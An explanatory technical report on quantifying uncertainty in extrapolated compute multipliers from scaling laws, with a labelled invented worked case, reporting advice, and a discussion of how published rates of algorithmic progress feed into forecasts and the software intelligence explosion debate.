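A bootstrap that always fits the same formula can't reveal that the formula is wrong. The researcher should therefore repeat the estimate with several formulas and floors, discard any that fit the runs worse than noise can explain, and report the range of multipliers from the rest. The formulas should be chosen before anyone sees their multipliers, so that nobody can drop one for giving an inconvenient result. This range isn't a confidence interval, and it can be too narrow if all the formulas are wrong in the same way.

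The researcher should also vary other fitting choices. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted scaling laws to three sets of runs, changing one choice at a time. Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of searching for the best rate at each size, changed the laws dramatically. Leaving out their models with more than about 100 million parameters greatly shifted the predicted best split between model size and training text. If removing the largest runs changes a multiplier substantially, adding larger runs might too.

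*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) automates part of setting the interval. It trains a neural network on artificial scaling curves of many shapes, and the network estimates a real curve's shape and the uncertainty from a few runs. The intervals still depend on which artificial curves the researchers chose.

### Calibrating on held-out errors

Bryant and Liu explain why bootstrapping the fit gives too narrow an interval for a new run. The bootstrap measures how much the fitted curve varies across resamples, which shrinks as runs are added. But adding runs doesn't remove the noise in the new run or the error from a formula with the wrong shape. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that most of the width of its prediction intervals for benchmark scores came from variation between models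 rather than uncertainty in the fit.

Bryant and Liu instead use conformal prediction, which sets the interval from the errors of earlier predictions. They collect these with the repeated held-out test from the previous section, and record each error as:

r = ln(predicted loss) − ln(measured loss)

For a 90% interval from n errors, they sort the errors and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. They call this q₊. Counting the same number of positions down from the largest error gives q₋. If the full curve predicts a loss of L̂, the interval for the measured loss is:

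L̂ × e^(−q₊) to L̂ × e^(−q₋)

If the curve usually predicted too high a loss, most of the errors are positive and the interval moves down. Every formula predicted the children's-story models badly, so Bryant and Liu got much wider intervals for them than for the Chinchilla runs.

For a compute multiplier, recording errors in the logarithm of the estimated compute is more direct than recording errors in loss, because the same error in loss changes the compute estimate more near the loss floor. If both recipes have enough runs, a researcher can record errors in the logarithm of the multiplier itself, which also accounts for how much the two curves' errors cancel.

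This method needs at least 19 held-out prediction errors for a two-sided 90% interval and at least 39 for a 95% interval. A ladder with one run at each of five budgets gives only three errors if every fit uses at least three runs. A laboratory can combine errors from earlier recipes, provided the new recipe is likely to behave like them.

The earlier predictions must also be similar to the new one. *OmniPilot* (2026) tested this for predictions of how fast language models run on different hardware. Intervals calibrated on randomly chosen measurements were meant to contain 80% of the results but contained only 66% to 73% for new combinations of model and hardware. Calibrating on whole combinations left out of the fit raised the share to 80–84% but made the intervals 1.34 to 1.51 times as wide. For scaling curves, the calibration should therefore use predictions of larger runs over a similar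 extrapolation distance, because errors over half an order of magnitude may be much smaller than errors over three. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that conformal intervals don't control errors outside the range of the calibration data.

The simplest check on intervals is to count how often they contain the actual value. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for two neural networks that predict benchmark scores and found that their 80% intervals contained 74.6% and 77.6% of the actual scores.

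| Method | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the fit | Random error in the fitted constants | Wrong formula, poor tuning, changes in the recipe; noise in a new run unless added |
| Bootstrap over seeds | Noise between runs, passed through the whole calculation | Wrong formula, poor tuning |
| Refits to subsets | Random error, after correcting for the overlap | Wrong formula, poor tuning |
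| Several formulas and floors | Differences between the formulas that fit the runs | Formulas not on the list, noise within each fit |
| Conformal prediction | All errors present in similar earlier predictions | New problems at larger scales, poor tuning shared by all the runs |

### A worked case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has trained its reference recipe at up to 10²⁰ FLOP and a candidate recipe at only up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and it wants to know whether to switch to the candidate. Losses from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 0.008.

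| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, reference recipe | Loss, candidate recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | No run | 3.507 |
| 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | No run | 3.206 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.070 | 2.978 |
| 3.16 × 10¹⁸ | No run | 2.766 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.680 | 2.606 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.400 | No run |

The reference point is a loss of 2.400, which the candidate has never reached.

The candidate needs more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the multiplier is below 10. Extending a straight line through the candidate's last two runs, on logarithmic axes, lowers this upper bound to 2.0. But these runs are noisy, and if the measured gap between their losses is two standard deviations smaller than the true gap, the bound rises to 2.7, which is the safer figure.

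A power law fitted to the three reference runs has a floor of about 1.7. With the same floor, the candidate's exponent is 0.150, and its curve reaches a loss of 2.400 at 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The central estimate of the multiplier is therefore 10²⁰ divided by 5.4 × 10¹⁹, or 1.8. The extrapolation distance is about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

**The fit-only interval.** With the floor fixed at 1.7 and the reference loss of 2.400 treated as exact, Fieller's method gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.1. Allowing for noise in the reference run widens the interval to about 1.5 to 2.3.

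**Other formulas.** The researcher accepts any curve that comes within 0.016, or two standard deviations, of all five candidate runs.

| Formula | Largest miss | Compute to reach 2.400 (FLOP) | Multiplier | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.032 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 | No |
| Floor of 1.5 | 0.014 | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | Yes |
| Floor of 1.7 | 0.008 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 | Yes |
| Floor of 1.9 | 0.011 | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 | Yes |
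| Floor of 2.0 | 0.016 | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | Yes |
| Floor of 2.1 | 0.022 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.9 | No |
| Saturating, floor of 1.7 | 0.016 | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 | Yes |

The accepted curves give multipliers from 1.2 to 2.1. Each estimate also has random error, and the 95% intervals together span 0.9 to 2.8.

The candidate's own runs allow only three held-out predictions, so the laboratory uses 60 from earlier recipes, each extrapolating by about one order of magnitude. From the errors in these predictions, the conformal method gives a 95% interval of ±2% in loss. If the candidate's curve is 2% too high, the multiplier is 2.9, and if the curve is 2% too low, it is 1.1.

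These steps give values from 0.9 to 2.9, but the straight-line bound rules out anything above 2.7. The laboratory should therefore report an estimate of 1.8 with a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.7. It shouldn't call this a 95% interval, because the range combines methods whose results mean different things.

The fit-only interval made the candidate look clearly better at this reference point, but the wider range includes a multiplier of 1. The laboratory can be more confident at smaller scales, where interpolation is enough:

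| Reference compute (FLOP) | Loss | Multiplier | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.070 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 | Measured |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.680 | 1.7 | 1.5 to 2.0 | Measured |
| 10²⁰ | 2.400 | *1.8* | *0.9 to 2.7* | *Candidate extrapolated by 0.7 orders of magnitude* |
| 10²¹ | No run | No estimate | No estimate | Both curves would need extending |

A candidate run with 10²⁰ FLOP would show directly which recipe is better at that budget.

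### What to report

A reader should be able to check how much of a multiplier comes from training runs and how much from a curve. Papers on scaling laws often leave out what this requires. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 provided the analysis code. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. Their checklist covers the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting method. A report on an extrapolated multiplier should also give:

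- the reference point, including the performance measure, the test data and the compute of both recipes;
- each recipe's measured range, with the number of budgets, the number of seeds and the amount of tuning;
- which curve was extended, and the extrapolation distance;
- the bound from the runs alone;
- the central estimate, with the formula and floor behind it;
- the interval, its confidence level, and what it covers and leaves out;
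- the spread across other formulas and floors, including the rejected ones;
- the errors on held-out runs, and the distance over which they were tested;
- the multiplier at several levels of compute, with measured and extrapolated values marked.

One sentence is often enough to explain what an interval leaves out. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives intervals for its prediction errors and states that they reflect the choice of held-out runs, but not "uncertainty from training seeds or fitting the laws".

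Charts should also show where the data end. Zhao and Ren draw the runs as circles, the fitted curve as a solid line, the extrapolation as a dashed line and the forecast as a diamond, inside a band that widens with distance. They state the band's assumptions in the caption. A chart of a multiplier should do this for both recipes and mark the horizontal gap between the curves at the reference point. In a table, extrapolated values can be in italics, but they also need a column or label that explains their basis, because the italics are easily lost when someone copies the number.

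### When to give only a bound

Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far one can safely extend a scaling law, so no fixed distance separates good estimates from bad ones. A bound is better than a central estimate if the accepted curves disagree so much that the estimate mainly reflects the choice of formula, or if one of the curves never reaches the reference performance. A bound is also better if the extrapolation extends much further than any held-out test has covered, or if performance is measured by a benchmark score with no regular trend.

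Suppose the reference recipe in the worked case also had a run with 10²² FLOP that reached a loss of 2.05. To match it, the candidate would need 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if the loss floor is 1.5, for a multiplier of about 5, but 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the floor is 2.0, for a multiplier of about 0.003. Curves with either floor fit the candidate's runs acceptably, so a central estimate would be uninformative. The straight-line method still gives an upper bound of about 20 after allowing for noise, and the laboratory should report only that bound.

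### Rewriting a claim

A paper might describe the worked case like this:

> Our recipe is 1.8 times as compute-efficient as the baseline (95% CI: 1.6 to 2.1).

The claim gives no reference point and doesn't mention that the new recipe never reached the baseline's loss. The interval covers only random error in one fit. A better version would be:

> At a loss of 2.68, which the baseline reached with 10¹⁹ FLOP, our recipe has a measured compute multiplier of 1.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.0). At a loss of 2.40, which the baseline reached with 10²⁰ FLOP, we estimate a multiplier of 1.8, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 2.7. This estimate extrapolates our recipe's curve 0.7 orders of magnitude beyond its largest run, which used 10¹⁹ FLOP. From the runs alone, we know only that this multiplier is below 10. The range allows for noise, loss floors from 1.5 to 2.0, a saturating curve and the errors of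 60 earlier predictions over similar distances. It does not allow for uneven tuning of the two recipes, or for changes in the curve above 10¹⁹ FLOP that did not occur with the earlier recipes.

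## Using extrapolated multipliers in rates of progress and forecasts

Forecasters usually want to know how fast AI methods improve, so they convert a total gain over several years into a gain per year. This makes an uncertain multiplier look much more precise than it is, but projecting the rate forward over the same number of years reproduces the full error.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

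If efficiency improved by a factor of M over T years, the average yearly gain is:

g = M^(1/T)

If M is wrong by a factor of k, g is wrong by a factor of only k^(1/T). A projection H years ahead is then wrong by a factor of k^(H/T).

For the total gain from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3,360, or anywhere from 485 to 35,860 depending on the exponents.

| Total gain over 11 years | Gain per year | Time for required compute to halve | Projected gain over the next 5 years |
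|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | 1.75 | 14.8 months | 17 |
| 3,360 | 2.09 | 11.3 months | 40 |
| 35,860 | 2.59 | 8.7 months | 118 |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of 74, but the yearly rates differ by a factor of less than 1.5. A reader who sees only "1.8 to 2.6 times per year" could think the rate is fairly well known. Projections from these rates differ by a factor of 7 over five years and 74 over eleven. Rounding the lower rate to 1.8 raises the eleven-year total from 485 to about 640.

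A difference of this size can affect policy. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposal to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, developers could train an equally capable one under the cap in 4.8 years at the fastest rate of progress in the table, or in 8.2 years at the slowest.

Simulations can also understate the error. If a forecaster draws a new rate for every year from the range of 1.75 to 2.59 and multiplies the results, high and low draws partly cancel, so the spread after eleven years is a factor of about 3.7 instead of 74. But if the fitted exponent is wrong, it is wrong for every year, so the simulation should draw one rate and keep it for the whole projection.

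Over periods shorter than a year, converting a multiplier to a yearly rate magnifies errors instead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter points out that this implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million. The two companies' methods may have differed for years, and the release dates are weak evidence of when either company's methods improved.

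### What the published rates extrapolate

The best-known rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Its researchers collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which progress acts like extra parameters and extra text:

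L = A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

Here t is time in years, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the effective model size and the effective amount of text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D.

A and B differ between benchmarks, but every model shares the same exponents and rates of progress. This assumes that a recipe from 2012 would have improved with compute as steeply as one from 2023. Nobody trained the old recipes at modern scale, so this can't be confirmed directly from the data. The researchers also tried versions with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. These predicted left-out models nearly as well as the chosen version, so the data are barely enough to distinguish steady progress at every scale from progress that grows with compute.

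A halving every 8 months is a gain of 2.8 times per year. At that rate, efficiency improves 22,000-fold in about 9.6 years and about 93,000-fold in eleven, so comparing the 22,000 with Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360 requires checking that both cover the same period. Halving times of 5 and 14 months, the ends of the interval, correspond to gains of 5.3 and 1.8 times per year, or about 17 million-fold and 380-fold over ten years.

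Epoch AI's review gives a central estimate of a factor of 3 per year from the same study, but its interval, recalculated with updated data, runs from 1.5 to 64. Compounded over ten years, that range becomes 58 to 10¹⁸. Few models can be used for such estimates because developers often don't disclose training compute and benchmarks become too easy before they can record a long trend. The review's author, who co-wrote the original study, guesses that progress in all of training, including post-training, is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

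Some researchers avoid fitting and extending a scaling curve by finding later models that match an earlier one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried this, and Epoch AI's table gives its range for the efficiency gain as 2 to 400 times per year. This approach treats two models from different developers as if they differed only in the date of their methods. The paper's data also included too few older models, over too narrow a range of compute, to test whether the gains change with scale.

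The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on labelled images halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. The second rate would mean that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 250,000 per year. The best recent models reached only about 87% without extra training data, so 88% was at the limit of what anyone could achieve, where a small gain in accuracy requires a huge amount of compute.

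Measurements on small models give lower rates. Patel and Han found that model designs and training text together improved 1.57 times per year from 2019 to 2025, measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their one-standard-deviation error bars run from 1.49 to 1.65. All the runs needed for this figure lie within their grid of compute budgets.

The recent project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares nanochat's training cost of $73 with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 6, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 times per year. The remaining factor includes gains from software that makes better use of the chips, which a multiplier in FLOP would leave out.

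| Source | Gain per year | Range | Where extrapolation enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 | Old recipes get the same exponents as new ones |
| The same study in Epoch AI's review | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | The same assumption, with updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | Curves from small models extend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | None at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but any use at the frontier |

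The narrowest range in the table belongs to the rate that says least about frontier models. It covers only noise in small runs.

### Laboratories don't choose compute at random

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a further problem with estimates from published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, but some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year. Laboratories also learn how good their methods are from small experiments before deciding how much compute and text to use. The fit can then attribute gains from better methods to more text, or the reverse.

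Whitfill simplifies the law to one input, the amount of training text. The estimated rate of progress is then a ratio:

rate = β_year / β

The numerator measures how fast log loss falls each year with the same amount of text, and the denominator, β, measures how fast it falls as the logarithm of the amount of text grows. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the fit overestimates β and underestimates the rate. This could happen because engineers who can prepare huge datasets also tend to know more about training. But a laboratory with much better methods might outperform the others with a modest dataset and see no reason to pay for a larger one. In that case, the fit underestimates β and overestimates the rate.

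Controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, give a β of about 0.37, while the fit to published models gave about 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the estimated growth rate could be about nine times too high. If that held for compute efficiency as a whole, required compute would halve every six years instead of every 8 months. Because the factor of nine applies to the growth rate, the total gain would shrink from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold.

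That correction is probably too large. Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, including the loss floor. The preferred version of the law sets the floor to zero, which lowers β. But this also lowers β_year by about the same proportion, so the ratio hardly changes. The original researchers found that adding a floor made little difference to their halving time.

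Whitfill also simulated the bias with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true growth rate at 45% per year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's unobserved quality and the logarithm of its dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so over ten years the true rate would produce about a 90-fold gain, while the two estimates would imply gains of about 5-fold and 11,000-fold. The size of the bias depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact values too seriously.

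Experiments such as Patel and Han's don't have this selection bias, because the researchers decide how much compute each recipe gets. However, their models are small, so applying the results to frontier models adds extrapolation error.

### Gains that don't multiply

Multiplying the multipliers for several improvements can overstate their combined effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the product was 21.7, but the measured combined multiplier was 7.9. This may be partly because different changes fix the same weakness. If a new optimizer and a new kind of normalization both make training more stable, whichever is added second has less instability left to fix.

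Gundlach and colleagues allow for this in their reconstruction of past progress by reducing the logarithm of each scale-independent gain by the same proportion, so that the product matches the measured total. In a separate estimate for small models, they multiply the 7.9 by figures from other papers without this adjustment: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The result is about 76. It would be about 36 if those three gains overlapped as much as the measured ones did.

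Patel and Han's results have a similar gap. Their separate multipliers, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model designs, have a product of about 44. But when they compared the oldest design and text with the newest of both, they got a joint rate of 1.57 per year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years, or between 11 and 20 with their error bars.

This can be true even though they found that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because that finding concerns benchmark scores, where adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation. Converting a lead in points into compute also depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. The multipliers multiply exactly if the leads add up exactly and every recipe has the same constant slope, but not if the slopes differ.

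Suppose better data is worth 4.3 points and a better model design 2.3 points, and a tenfold cut in compute lowers the score of a recipe with only one of these changes by 4 points. The separate multipliers are then about 12 and 3.7. Suppose also that a recipe with both changes gains 6.6 points, the sum of the separate gains. If its score also falls by 4 points per tenfold cut, the joint multiplier is about 44, but if it falls by 5.6 points, the joint multiplier is only 15.

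The cause could also be an exception to the additive pattern. The 88% describes the whole grid of 49 combinations, and the newest design with the newest text is only one of them. The joint measurement of 15 is the better figure for the combined gain because it requires no assumption about slopes or interactions.

Forecasters can count gains twice when they multiply algorithmic progress by growth in hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed. After it buys more chips, communication between them cuts this to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might call this a compute multiplier of 1.5. A forecaster who already assumes the larger number of chips will run at 60% would count the same improvement twice by applying that multiplier. Measuring the multiplier in FLOP avoids this, because the engineers'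 work changes how fast the chips run, not how many operations training takes.

### Gains that come from larger training runs

A yearly rate of progress in methods can also include gains that come from growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a world in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. Suppose the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. A study that compares each year's models with LSTMs would find an extra tenfold gain over the seven years, about 39% per year, although nobody had improved the methods since 2018.

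Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' compute multiplier grows by about 63% per year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress is then zero.

Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates in its notes that efficiency doubles about every 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, but about every 13 months if compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at fixed compute comes from replacing LSTMs.

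### Could software progress feed on itself?

The difference is central to the debate over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. Many models of it depend on a ratio called the return to research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

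Research inputs include people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply r by two other quantities, which measure how strongly efficiency raises AI capabilities and how strongly capabilities raise research effort. They also collected several of the published rates. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that research inputs triple every year, and uses the logarithm of each yearly factor as the growth rate.

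| Gain per year | What the rate describes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3 | Pretraining, from published models | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | All of training | 1.14 |
| 10 | All of training, Epoch AI's higher estimate | 2.10 |

The choice of rate alone can therefore decide whether such a model predicts an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measured this dependence with a model in which AI has to become both more efficient and able to do more kinds of research task. An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs would remove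 24%.

During a software intelligence explosion, the compute for each training run would stay roughly constant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that estimates of r are too high if they include gains that appeared only because training runs grew. The size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress, and Davidson uses invented numbers to compare two methods.

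A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using a newer recipe, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can estimate its progress in two ways:

- **At the new model's scale.** According to the 2025 recipe's scaling curve, that recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a multiplier of about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.
- **At the old model's scale.** The company trains the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the multiplier is 2.5.

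The 2.5 is the better input for calculating r, because it leaves out the benefit of tripling the compute. If research inputs also tripled over the year, r would be 1.10 with the first method and 0.83 with the second. A modest correction can therefore matter a lot when r is close to 1, because it can move r from above 1 to below it.

Davidson nevertheless expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably compare their recipes every few months. Compute for the largest runs grows little in that time, so each comparison includes little benefit from scale. In the example, the first method's result is 33% higher than the second's. If the company instead made four equal improvements during the year and measured each as it arrived, growth in compute would inflate the year's total by only about 7%. This assumes that the improvements depend equally on scale and that compute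 grows steadily.

Both of Davidson's methods extend the 2025 recipe's curve past its largest run. The first extends it by one order of magnitude, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second by 0.4 orders of magnitude. If the fitted exponent were 10% too large, the first multiplier would fall from 3.3 to 2.7 and the second from 2.5 to 2.3. If it were 14% too large, the first would fall to 2.5, which would completely hide the effect of scale. The company could mistake an error in the curve for a scale-dependent gain, or the reverse.

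The company could avoid extrapolating by training the 2026 recipe on smaller budgets until it matched the 2025 model. If the multiplier in the example changes with compute as a power law, the new recipe would need about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a multiplier of 2.1. The company could measure this multiplier directly, but it applies to a somewhat smaller scale than the multiplier of 2.5.

Epoch AI's reviewer is less optimistic about progress at fixed compute, because most of Gundlach and colleagues' total comes from scale-dependent gains. If much of the measured progress came from larger runs, models that attribute it all to research effort overstate r. The reviewer now considers an explosion less likely than before, while also believing that software progress is faster than the 3 times per year that earlier analyses assumed. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic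 progress.

The disagreement is partly about which rate goes into r. Scale can greatly inflate a rate that compares modern models with those of 2012, because compute grew by many orders of magnitude in between. It can only slightly inflate a rate built from comparisons a few months apart. Davidson's case therefore depends on how companies calculate figures such as the rumoured 10 times per year, and that part is a guess.

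Two arguments also suggest that fixed compute might matter less than the history implies, though neither gives a rate of progress. In the year before Epoch AI's review, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and the reviewer thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Forethought adds in its notes that larger training runs may make new improvements worth finding. An explosion that began after much more growth in compute could use these improvements, even if past progress at fixed compute was slow.

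Davidson wants companies to publish the data needed to compare the two methods, which could resolve much of the uncertainty. Companies can already afford the runs this requires. The main extra expense is training each new recipe once at the previous model's scale.
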